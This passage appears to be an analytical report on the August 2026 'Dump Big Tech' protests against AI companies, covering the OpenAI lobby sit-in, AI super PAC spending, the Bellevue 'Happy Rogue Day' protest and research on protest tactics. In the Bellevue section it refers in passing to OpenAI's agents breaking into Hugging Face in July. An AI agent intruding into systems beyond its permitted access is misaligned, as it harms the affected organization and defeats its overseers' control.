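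The organizers chose August because Congress is in recess and members return to their districts, where constituents can visit their offices and attract local press coverage. People's Action had used the 2025 recess the same way, with an "Accountability August" against the Republican budget law. The 2026 recess also fell less than three months before the midterm elections. The best-documented actions all took place between Saturday 8 August and Friday 14 August, which fits the "week of action" that People's Action had announced, although other accounts describe a month of actions.

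The campaign asked elected officials to "dump Big Tech". *Tell your state legislators to #DumpBigTech*, the Action Network page for Kairos Action's letter, describes this as cutting off "all ties that bind them" to the corporate interests of technology billionaires. The page recorded 6,769 letters sent, toward a goal of 12,800.

In support of the demand, People's Action objected that families were paying for data centers through higher utility bills, that the centers ran on fossil fuels, and that technology companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on elections. It also said that AI was taking jobs, undermining teachers and harming children, and that the companies were helping the federal government track people. It did not mention AI systems escaping their developers' control.

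The broad slogan made it easy for a climate group, an immigrant group and a student group to protest in the same week, but it also made success hard to recognize. A senator could claim to have dumped Big Tech by returning a donation, voting against a data center subsidy or opposing a surveillance contract, and it is unclear which of these would have satisfied the organizers. QuitGPT had been much clearer about what would end its own boycott.

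### The August actions

The fullest account of the protests is In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, a 14 September opinion article by participants Stephanie Jordan, who opposes a planned data center in Michigan, and Mary Armas, a high school student who marched in New Jersey. The table lists the events they describe, with the sizes they or the organizers reported.

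| Date | Place | Reported size | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August | North Hydro Park, Ypsilanti, Michigan | More than 100 | A data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| 10 August | Washington, D.C. | More than 30 | OpenAI's lobbying office |
| 12 August | Hazleton, Pennsylvania | Dozens | Rep. Rob Bresnahan, a Republican |
| 12 August | New York City | More than 300 | The office of Palantir, a data analysis company |
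| 13 August | Union County, New Jersey | "Scores" | Rep. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican |

Protesters in Hazleton asked Bresnahan to oppose more data centers in Pennsylvania and to refuse money from technology billionaires such as Peter Thiel. Marchers in Union County criticized Kean for accepting thousands of dollars from AI firms. They worried about chatbots' effects on young people and about the use of surveillance technology by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). People at the New York rally, the largest of the five, protested Palantir's work for ICE and called on Congress to take a stand against the company.

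Ypsilanti is where local officials did most of what the protesters wanted. On 18 August the township's trustees voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on large expansions of electrical infrastructure, which was meant to slow the project. The local water board said it would not supply data centers for up to a year. In early September the city council gave preliminary approval to a 60-day emergency moratorium. But by Jordan and Armas's account, residents had been fighting the project for two years, so a rally ten days before the trustees' vote can account for only a small part of the result. The university has since confirmed that it will build at Hydro Park anyway. The project also fits the label "Big Tech" only loosely, because it is a public university's collaboration with a federal laboratory on a center for classified nuclear weapons research.

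The organizers spoke of actions in "more than 20 states" before and during the campaign, and news outlets repeated the figure. Jordan and Armas later counted more than 40 actions and more than a thousand participants. These figures all come from people who took part, and nobody independent appears to have checked them.

If these figures are about right, most of the protests were small. The five events in the table together drew roughly 500 people. If the total was only a little over a thousand, the other 35 or so actions drew about 15 people each, much like the smaller conservative rallies in July. Dump Big Tech also held fewer than a third as many events as Humans First had organized for a single Saturday.

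### The sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office

On Monday 10 August, more than 30 student activists occupied the front lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, D.C., where OpenAI had recently opened a lobbying office nicknamed "The Workshop". The building is a few blocks from the White House. According to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, the occupation followed a training session on organizing college campuses against technology companies, held by Sunrise, QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America.

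The students unfurled a large banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future". Some held signs that said "OpenAI Bought My Senator". They stayed for about two hours, until police entered the lobby and arrested 13 of them at 2:30 p.m.

Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, used a police incident report to confirm the number of arrests Sunrise had announced. The report lists the charge as "unlawful entry" and shows that officers took seven people to one police station, four to a second and two to a third. The next day, Wilkins could not find out who the arrested people were or where they were. The number of arrests is the best-documented fact about the campaign because it is the only figure that does not rest on the organizers' word.

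The students made the campaign's general demand, that politicians dump Big Tech. In a joint statement from Sunrise and QuitGPT, Raya Gupta, a student organizer who attended, said that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water or any power in politics, "since our elections keep getting bought by Big Tech". Aru Shiney-Ajay, Sunrise's executive director, accused technology billionaires of spending millions on "legalized bribes" to stop regulation.

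A lobbying office was a more obvious place to make that complaint than an engineering office like the one in Bellevue. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI had lobbied to stop states from writing their own AI rules and to gain legal immunity when someone uses its technology for mass killing.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

The signs about a bought senator referred to AI industry money, which had entered American politics very quickly. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC, began in August 2025. It wants Congress to pass a single set of federal AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the group's finances, shows that the group spends on Democrats through one affiliate, Think Big, and on Republicans through another, American Mission. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

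By the tracker's count, the network raised $80.8 million, about $75 million of it from two venture capitalists and one married couple. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each in two installments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million in September 2025. The committee's report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for January to March 2026 shows receipts of exactly $25 million, which matches the second installment from Andreessen and Horowitz (Leading the Future, 2026). The money linked to OpenAI is therefore the Brockmans' own, although the protesters understandably saw little difference between the company and its president.

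Leading the Future spent much less on candidates than its opponents had feared. In August, Common Dreams cited a projection of $200 million for the midterms. In March, the super PAC itself planned to spend $125 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The tracker shows $37.6 million spent directly for or against candidates across 50 races. That figure excludes Build American AI's spending on issue campaigns, so the network spent more than that on politics overall.

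Some of the spending supported candidates who were likely to win, through advertising that told voters little about AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican running in a safe seat, a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the advertisement mentioned investing in technology to "defeat China" but did not explicitly refer to AI. Gober won his primary in March, as did two other Republicans the network had backed in seats their party was almost certain to keep.

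The most expensive race was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The network spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who lost to Micah Lasher in June. AI money was on both sides, so his loss does not show that the industry bought the result. Bores had the support of a rival network, Public First, which favors stricter regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on condition that none of it went to elections, and Anthropic's chief executive personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks together had spent $21.3 million on Bores's candidacy. If the tracker's figure is right, about $13 million of this supported him, more than was spent against him.

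Nationally, too, the safety side had spent slightly more by late June. Fortune (2026) reported that groups like Public First had spent nearly $28 million and groups like Leading the Future $22 million, and judged that AI companies were getting very little for their money. Dump Big Tech's organizers objected to corporate money in elections in general, which would include both networks, but they named Leading the Future and OpenAI far more often than Anthropic.

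After the primaries the industry became more cautious. Sledge, writing five days before the election, calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, says the Leading the Future network had reported $34 million in cash and had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October.

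The network's largest general election bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina, who lost. It spent $5.2 million supporting her, some of it through a new committee created to help candidates who favored data centers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, which had an obvious interest in saying so, calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

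*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the day after the election, reports that overall, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the combined $250 million, so the results mainly reflect how those groups fared.

A weaker version of the protesters' charge still stands. AI money could not reliably defeat candidates whom voters wanted, but a super PAC can gain influence without changing who wins. It can earn the gratitude of candidates in safe seats and make other politicians fear being targeted next. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress had come from this kind of fear and that the November losses had reduced it. Supporting the claim "OpenAI Bought My Senator"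 would require evidence that a member of Congress changed a vote on AI because of Leading the Future, which spending records cannot provide.

### Brockman's donation and the Pentagon contract

Records show that OpenAI received a $200 million Pentagon contract before Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump super PAC. Common Dreams reported the opposite order in its article on the sit-in, citing the contract as an apparent benefit of OpenAI's ties to the president.

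The contract began on 16 June 2025, according to the federal record reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts. OpenAI (2025) announced its new program for government customers the same day. The donation came almost three months later, in September. News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* takes the month from MAGA Inc.'s FEC filing, and Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift* gives the day as 12 September.

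The contract was also worth less to OpenAI than the $200 million the Pentagon announced. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 at the time of the award, and the total committed was still about $2 million when the record was last updated in March 2026.

A donation made in September could not have persuaded the Pentagon to sign in June unless Brockman had promised it beforehand, and no public evidence suggests he had. The donation could still have been meant to win goodwill for later decisions. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* reports that before the couple's two large gifts that fall, Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. OpenAI's February 2026 deal with the Pentagon came after the gift, but Anthropic's dispute was the immediate reason for the deal, and the timing alone cannot show that the money helped.

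### Whether national groups manufactured the anger

Defenders of data centers also complain about hidden money. In April 2026 Power the Future, an advocacy group that supports fossil fuel production, published *Manufactured Outrage*, a report on the national organizations that oppose data centers. The report argues that these organizations create an impression of local revolt to help Democrats and obstruct President Trump. Its chart of the groups involved includes the Athena Coalition, a partner in Dump Big Tech.

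Some of its evidence is solid. An organizer for Food & Water Watch told WIRED that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea". The Sierra Club, a large environmental group, gives local activists talking points and sample emails. Food & Water Watch's two biggest institutional gifts in 2023, worth $8.25 million together, came through community foundations, which can conceal the original donor. This leaves the movement open to a charge of inconsistency, because it criticizes Leading the Future for obscuring the sources of its funding.

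The Dump Big Tech groups used a shared script. People's Action in its emails and Kairos Action in its letter used the same words to complain that companies profit "while our families suffer and taxpayers foot the bill". But the groups put their names to the campaign and openly called it national, so there was little deception. The conservative protests in July also had professional help, from a public relations firm.

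The claim that the anger is manufactured is much weaker. The report concedes that the residents at town meetings are real and that their worries about water and power bills are legitimate. Gallup found 71% opposed in March, three months before the Stop Data Centers Coalition launched. Annenberg later found that most Republicans were also opposed, and environmental groups that support Democrats would struggle to manipulate them. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that local officials, who answer to local voters, had proposed more than 120 moratoria in 38 states by June.

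Bove also reports evidence that slightly supports the critics. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, only 8% of people who opposed data centers said they lived near one. Some of the others probably live near one without knowing it, since the Pew Research Center estimates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center. But Pew also found that living close to one makes little difference to people's opinions. Most opponents must therefore have formed their views from news, politics or conversation rather than from living near a data center, and national campaigns can be one source of those views.

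Miquel Vila, an analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, thinks that many of these people are really objecting to AI. He told Bove that they treat data centers as the physical form of AI and believe that stopping the centers will stop AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between its two surveys, while opinions of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Among people who used AI many times a month, 60% opposed a local data center, close to the 64% among people who never used it.

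## The protest in Bellevue on 14 August 2026

The Bellevue protest was much more playful than the sit-in at OpenAI's Washington, D.C., office four days earlier. The main public account is a short GeekWire article published on Monday, 17 August.

### In the lobby

The demonstrators came to City Center Plaza with balloons and whistles, and the "AI agents" among them wore hot pink vests. Some of the group went into the lobby, where they danced and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". GeekWire does not report anyone trying to reach OpenAI's floors upstairs.

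The joke reversed the roles from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This time, people dressed as agents went to OpenAI's office, presumably uninvited. The balloons and the wording suggest a birthday party, and the line roughly fits the tune of "Happy Birthday to You", though GeekWire does not name the tune.

GeekWire does not report how many people took part, how long they stayed or how the protest ended. It mentions no arrests in Bellevue. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the same article reports the arrests in Washington, D.C., and would probably have mentioned any in Bellevue that its reporter knew about. The article includes no comment from the police, the building's owner or OpenAI, although GeekWire had asked OpenAI for one.

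The photographs came from Troublemakers Community, one of the organizers. They are good evidence of the costumes, but an organizer can leave out pictures that show a small crowd or an argument with a security guard. GeekWire does not say whether it had a reporter at the protest.

### The organizers

GeekWire names five organizers: the Oil & Gas Action Network, Troublemakers Community, Washington AI Resistance, the Salish Sea Action Collective and QuitGPT. It does not say what each contributed.

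The Oil & Gas Action Network normally works against fossil fuels, and trains, organizes and mobilizes people for what it calls a "climate justice movement". InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, has published a hostile profile of the group. *Oil and Gas Action Network* calls it "radical" but describes much the same work, including training for activists and protests against energy projects and the institutions that finance them. According to the profile, the network began in 2017, is based in Berkeley, California, and had revenue of about $1.5 million in 2022. It is therefore an outside group with paid expertise in staging protests, although nothing shows how much of that expertise it used in Bellevue.

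Longtime members of 350 Seattle, a climate group, founded the local group Troublemakers to train people for direct action, according to a 350 Seattle newsletter (2024). In direct action, protesters intervene themselves, for example by occupying a building, instead of only asking officials to act. Troublemakers' *Nonviolent Direct Action Training, May 17th* (2026) advertises a typical session, a three-hour workshop at a Seattle church. Participants would learn about their legal rights, practice calming tense situations and role-play a protest.

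The group also ran a longer course, *Agents of Change* (2026), with three webinars and a weekend of practice, that was to end in "a real action". The sign-up form does not mention OpenAI or Bellevue. The "AI agents" in Bellevue may have been graduates of the course, given its name, but the shared wording may be a coincidence.

Troublemakers (2025) calls itself "climate-focused" on its Bluesky profile, but most of its posts from July to November 2025 were about other causes, including a weekly Friday rally outside Seattle's federal building in support of federal workers and immigrants, protests against Elon Musk, and a boycott of T-Mobile. Its methods then were similar to those in Bellevue. People danced the electric slide at one Friday rally, and another was a Halloween costume parade. The group had also thanked volunteers for handing out whistles, which activists were using to warn neighbors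 about immigration agents. Troublemakers also supplied the photographs, so it may have done much of the staging in August, but no one has reported who designed it.

Washington AI Resistance (WA-AIR) is the only one of the five that works mainly on AI in Washington state. It grew out of public meetings that Troublemakers, 350 Seattle and the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) held in the fall and winter of 2025. Seattle DSA, Troublemakers, and 350 Seattle's *AI People's Forum* (2025) announced the first meeting, a discussion of data centers, water and energy planned for 19 November. In the state legislature's 2026 session, the network supported bills on AI and data centers, most of which failed.

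It did much better in Seattle. In April, news broke that four companies had proposed five large data centers to the city's electric utility, which together would have used a third as much electricity as the city currently does. Common Dreams reports that more than 98,000 residents sent letters asking for a pause, and that two of the companies dropped their plans while the letters were coming in. In June the city council voted 9–0 for a one-year moratorium on new large data centers, making Seattle the largest US city to have passed one. The Common Dreams reporter belongs to WA-AIR, as an editor's note discloses, so the article's account of how much the network contributed deserves some caution, though the vote is a matter of public record.

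On the day of the vote, WA-AIR launched a set of proposals built on four values: fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Washington AI Resistance's *People's AI Bill of Rights* calls the corporate race for AI "an existential threat to our communities, our jobs, and our future". The policies that go with it are more ordinary than that sounds:

- a statewide moratorium on data centers until laws require them to run on renewable energy and protect water supplies
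- a ban on secrecy agreements between data center developers and governments
- a ban on facial recognition in consumer goods
- a fee to make up for tax revenue lost to automation
- civil and criminal liability for chief executives whose products harm people in the state

The network planned to collect comments around the state over the summer and then turn the proposals into bills for the 2027 session. The Bellevue protest took place during this work, in a city where Seattle's moratorium does not apply.

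QuitGPT, the boycott campaign, is the only organizer whose main target is OpenAI. Ethical Consumer, a British magazine and website, describes the people behind the campaign as democracy activists worried that AI companies are helping authoritarianism grow in the United States. QuitGPT's involvement may help explain why the demonstrators went to OpenAI's building, even though Microsoft and Amazon have a far larger presence in the area.

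A party in an office lobby also suited QuitGPT. Its organizers told Psst.org in *Raving Against the Machine* that "we're not taking ourselves too seriously", and they were pleased that Berkeley students were planning a QuitGPT rave. On 15 May the campaign co-hosted a "ClosedAI Block Party" in a Manhattan park, with music, food, art-making and help in switching away from big technology companies' products. *Closed AI* (2026), the invitation from QuitGPT, Luddites of NYC and SunriseNYC, accused OpenAI of "bribing Trump with a $25 million donation", although the money came from Greg Brockman and his wife. It also invited people to help "CLOSE OpenAI for GOOD". That goes further than QuitGPT's own demands, which OpenAI could meet and stay in business. The partners may have wanted more than QuitGPT did, or the slogan may have been chosen for the pun.

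The Salish Sea Action Collective is the hardest group to categorize, because GeekWire gives only its name. The name suggests a regional group, and possibly an environmental one, since the Salish Sea is the network of coastal waters, including Puget Sound, between Washington state and British Columbia.

### What the organizers wanted

GeekWire reports no demands specific to Bellevue. Dump Big Tech addressed its general demand to elected officials, and it is unclear what the demonstrators wanted OpenAI to do. QuitGPT already had a list of demands for OpenAI, but WA-AIR's proposals were for lawmakers.

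The protest's aims are clearer from its organizers than from its song. Two of the five are climate groups, and a third grew partly out of climate organizing. None comes from the AI safety movement, which had supplied most of the earlier protesters at OpenAI's headquarters. Troublemakers was already calling data centers "a climate disaster" in October 2025, nine months before the breach, and it made the same complaint afterwards. Bishop (2026), in *AI optimism meets data center backlash as protesters disrupt Seattle AI Week*, reports that its members interrupted the opening panel of a business event on 26 October to object to the building of more data centers. The protesters probably used the breach as a topical joke and would have protested without it.

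People's Action also stressed global warming in its message to supporters that week and wrote of watching "the Pacific Northwest burn". This was both a local and a national complaint for a climate group near Seattle.

The Bellevue demonstration was about AI as well as the climate, though. According to its fundraising page, WA-AIR is concerned about jobs and surveillance, and its members include technologists and environmental advocates. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle, a founding member of the network, told Common Dreams that people see data centers as "the bridge to AI" and are unhappy with AI. The analyst Miquel Vila had made much the same point as a criticism, but Jones seemed to see it as a reason to organize.

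Troublemakers took a milder position in 2025. The post that called data centers a disaster also said that machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, should proceed "with the right guardrails", which is much less than Pause AI would want.

According to GeekWire, the protesters' concerns included an AI race that they say is "accelerating beyond anyone's control". At a Pause AI march, this would mean that companies were about to build machines that nobody could stop. WA-AIR uses the word "race" mainly for a political problem, in which companies release products with little oversight and their owners give politicians money to prevent regulation. The Bellevue demonstrators may have meant either or both, since a song about rogue agents suits people who fear the models as well as people who only distrust the company.

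### Reactions

Most of the recorded comments were about the performance. GeekWire wrote that the people in the lobby came across "like members of a community acting troupe". It quoted an X user who called the event possibly "the most unserious protest of all time", and reported that the New York Post, a tabloid read nationally, had called it "cringeworthy". A single X post is very weak evidence of what people online thought. QuitGPT's organizers had described their own campaign in similar terms, so the insult would not have bothered them much.

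GeekWire nevertheless judged the national coverage "a win for the protesters", because it drew attention to their concerns about data centers, energy use and the AI race. The Post's article, published within three days, was more attention than a small protest in a suburban office lobby usually gets. But GeekWire names no other national outlet, and the one word it quotes from the Post is about style. Readers could easily have laughed at the vests without learning that the organizers objected to data centers.

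The protest was still attracting scorn more than five weeks later. On 21 September, the conservative blog Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). Its subtitle puts the word "protests" in quotation marks and groups Bellevue with events in San Francisco and Poland. Hot Air, another conservative site, carried the commentary under the same headline on 26 September (Welborn, 2026).

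In one sense, the Bellevue protest was "manufactured", because organizers planned it and prepared the props, including the pink vests. The same is true of nearly every other demonstration. At least two of the groups regularly train protesters, and the Oil & Gas Action Network's involvement means that the protest was not purely local.

The evidence is against the idea that outsiders invented a grievance that people near Seattle did not have. Troublemakers and its partners were holding public meetings about data centers nine months before Dump Big Tech came to Bellevue. Organizers also encouraged the letters to Seattle's council, but it is difficult to persuade tens of thousands of residents to write if they do not care. "Panic" is also a poor description of the Bellevue groups. Eastman begins with a march in San Francisco whose participants warned of rogue agents and human extinction. The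 Bellevue organizers borrowed the idea of rogue agents for a song, but their published complaints were mostly about electricity, water, jobs and political donations.

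## Whether comic protest and press coverage help a cause

GeekWire thought that national coverage of the Bellevue protest was a win even though the New York Post had mocked it. Whether it was a win depends on how success is measured. A protest can get attention without readers learning what it was about, and those who understand the complaint may still disagree with it. Even if the public agrees, governments and companies may not change what they do. Berglund (2026) likewise asked separately whether Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, got into the news, got its message across and shifted public opinion.

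### Attention

The Bellevue protest got attention, probably because of the vests and the song. Research finds that more disruptive protests get noticed too. The University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025) reports that actions such as throwing paint at a painting raise public awareness of climate change but risk a backlash. In 2023 the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found in nationally representative polls that the issue became significantly more prominent in people's minds afterwards, but the other results were mixed.

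The Grand National protest is a poor guide to the size of any effect in Bellevue, because Animal Rising interrupted a famous national event, while the Bellevue demonstrators danced in a lobby and drew only a handful of articles. Nobody seems to have measured how many people read those articles or remembered them.

### Whether the message got through

Communication researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for journalists' habit of describing how protesters look and behave at the expense of what they want. The coverage of the Bellevue protest partly fits this pattern. GeekWire mentioned data centers, energy use and the AI race, but it quoted the song and a stranger on X and none of the demonstrators. It left out political donations and jobs, and it named Dump Big Tech without explaining the campaign's demand.

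Coverage of the Washington, D.C. sit-in four days earlier reported more of the campaign's arguments. Common Dreams, which was sympathetic, covered super PAC money, lobbying, jobs, water and data centers. Wilkins described the students as "storming" the office, but also quoted Raya Gupta at length on jobs, drinking water and elections. Even the conservative blog Legal Insurrection reported some of the students' complaints. *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists* (LaChance, 2026) put "occupying" in quotation marks, but its summary line was Gupta's warning about the balance of power between "the people and the billionaires".

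Part of the difference may come from the outlets, since a local technology site and a progressive news site have different interests. Preparation probably mattered too. Sunrise and QuitGPT gave reporters a statement to quote, and the students wrote their complaint on their signs. The Bellevue protesters' song had no lyrics about electricity or campaign donations, though they could have sung about power bills and still used the vests and balloons.

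The tone of coverage may matter as well as its content. Testori (2026) found that media framing and activists' tactics were associated with how people judged climate activism, and that these judgments were associated with willingness to support climate action that required some personal sacrifice. These correlations do not prove that a word like "cringeworthy" reduces support for a movement, but they are a reason to doubt that all publicity is good. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a research summary from the University of Hamburg, advises activists that coverage is more likely to deal with substance when people see the form of protest as legitimate.

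People also judge the same tactic differently depending on who uses it. In a Dutch survey experiment, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found more public support for a protest when the movement behind it was critical of environmental policy than when it was pro-environment. Two of the Bellevue organizers were climate groups, so some readers may have disliked the organizers before reading about the vests.

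### Support for the activists and for the cause

Most experiments on whether protest wins people over are about disruption, so they are more relevant to the sit-in than to the singing. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments comparing people's reactions to milder and more extreme protests for causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. It defines extreme actions as those observers would see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site.

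Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. The later experiments suggested that this happened because people thought the actions were immoral, felt less emotional connection to the activists and so identified with them less.

Extreme tactics also reduced support among people who shared the activists' politics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked a clinic's entrance. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, nearly all of whom were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists expected such tactics to increase popular support, so organizers' confidence in a tactic is not much evidence that it works.

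A French experiment comes closest to the Washington sit-in because one of the protests it tested was the occupation of an office building. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered test on a representative sample of 8,001 people. Apart from a control group, participants read about an office occupation, a peaceful march, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control group, people who read about the extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme actions. A two-hour occupation of a lobby was presumably toward the mild end of that range.

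In other studies, disruptive tactics made people dislike the activists but did not measurably reduce support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in the UK. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. Those who read about the harsher tactics viewed the activists less favorably, but the researchers found no evidence that they supported climate action less. Joly similarly found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists, but that it did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals.

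The French study was much larger than Nylund's, so it was better at detecting small losses of support. It therefore seems likely that disruptive tactics can reduce support for a cause, at least briefly, but usually by less than they reduce support for the activists themselves.

All of these experiments control who sees what. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that this removes the main advantage of a dramatic protest, its larger audience. An action that persuades each reader a little less could still persuade more people overall. This holds as long as the average reader moves in the activists' direction. If each reader becomes slightly more hostile, as in the French experiment, a larger audience hurts the cause more.

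The best way to settle this is to test real coverage. Vandeweerdt, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, describes preliminary results from a study that did so. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years, drew a random sample of 100, weighted by readership, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of adults. The effects on opinion were mixed but mostly favorable. This gives some support to GeekWire's view, because real articles include any hostility the press had shown. But readers could miss the subject of the Bellevue protest more easily than that of these protests, where people talked about the environment and disrupted things for its sake.

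Nearly all of this research also leaves it unclear whether effects last, because most experiments ask for people's opinions within minutes. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that the initial backlash against the Grand National protest had faded after six months, so a small gain in support might fade just as quickly.

### Whether one group's tactics help another

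A disruptive group might also help its more moderate allies by making them look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about one group, whose goals and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone.

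In the first experiment, on animal rights, some participants read about a group that blocked traffic, kept people out of meat companies' offices and poured blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks. Their support for the moderate group averaged 5.25, compared with 5.01 among participants who read that the first group used peaceful tactics. In the second experiment, on climate, the radicals damaged property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderates was 73.2 among participants who read about these tactics and 69.3 among those who read about peaceful ones. Both differences are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical goals alone did not increase support for the moderates in either experiment.

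In the animal rights experiment, the radicals' tactics reduced their own support by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderates gained. Such tactics make sense for a movement only if the moderates are the ones who need public support. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design also favored finding an effect, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them.

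*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 trying to block the M25, the motorway around London. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, within two weeks. But other things could have changed in that time, and the French experiment found no benefit to a moderate group. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) reports two studies that used fake newspaper articles. In one, with 485 people, a radical group increased support for the moderates. In the other, with 455, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

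The arrests in Washington may not have made the Bellevue singers look more harmless or likable, because that effect depends on people seeing two separate groups, and the two August protests shared a campaign and an organizer, QuitGPT. The moderate animal rights group in Simpson and colleagues' study also sang at its demonstrations, but they warn that the benefit to moderates could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that radicals and moderates are really the same. Eastman did something like this by grouping the Bellevue protest with a march about human extinction. Groups with no link to the campaign, such as a neighborhood association opposing a data center, would have had a better chance of benefiting from the arrests.

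### Whether being funny helps

The best-known argument for comic protest comes from Srdja Popovic, a leader of the Serbian student movement against Slobodan Milošević, and the American scholar Sophia McClennen. They recommend "dilemma actions", which leave the target with no good response. In Popovic's favorite example, activists put Milošević's face on a barrel in a Belgrade street and left a stick for passersby to hit it with. The police could let people keep hitting the barrel or look foolish by removing it, and they removed it.

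*How to Sharpen a Nonviolent Movement* (2023), from Popovic's training organization CANVAS, estimates that dilemma actions make a nonviolent campaign "11 to 14 percent more likely to succeed". These must be percentage points, since according to the article, nonviolent campaigns succeed about half the time and dilemma actions can raise this to 64%.

That would be a very large effect, and the jokes may not have caused all of it. Campaigns with more members, better organizers and weaker opponents may also be better able to pull off a clever stunt. Activists are more likely to remember and write up a prank that worked, so collections of cases probably contain too many successes. CANVAS also teaches these methods. The research is largely about struggles for democracy, in which a regime that cannot tolerate mockery is easy to provoke, whereas OpenAI is a company in a country where people routinely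 make fun of companies.

The Bellevue protest was not much of a dilemma action. OpenAI could easily ignore the singing, and there is no report that it did anything else. The sit-in, which was not comic, came closer to creating a dilemma because somebody had to choose between leaving students in the lobby and having the police remove them in front of photographers. The arrests then became news.

Experiments have found modest benefits from humor. Verhulsdonk et al. (2022) tested joking and serious political attacks in the United States and the Netherlands. Jokes at an opponent's expense hurt the target as much as serious attacks did and were less likely to backfire on the attacker. They could also improve people's opinion of the attacker, especially when people found them amusing. Riquelme et al. (2021) found that humor with a subversive point made people more willing to act against sex discrimination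 than ordinary humor did, but no more than a message without jokes.

On this evidence, a joke can protect protesters from resentment if the audience laughs. The Bellevue demonstrators probably did not seem immoral to many people, so they avoided the main cause of the loss of support that Feinberg and colleagues found. They did risk looking silly, and observers may be just as reluctant to identify with people who embarrass them, but none of these experiments tested that.

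There is hardly any research on protests about AI in particular. After a rally in Boston in November 2026, Fantl and Riggs had eight AI safety researchers shout a series of chants in a small room and rate each for ease, fun and message (*Scoring AI safety rally chants*, 2026). The ratings could help an organizer choose a chant that people can pick up quickly, but they don't show how passersby would react, because everyone in the room already agreed with the cause.

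### Changes in policy and company conduct

A sit-in or a song could matter even if it persuaded no member of the public. Feinberg and colleagues accept that extreme protest can put effective pressure on institutions. The usual mistake is to credit a protest with a decision made around the same time. In March, for example, OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms of its Pentagon contract the day before QuitGPT supporters gathered at its headquarters. That demonstration could not have influenced the decision, though the wider criticism that week may well have.

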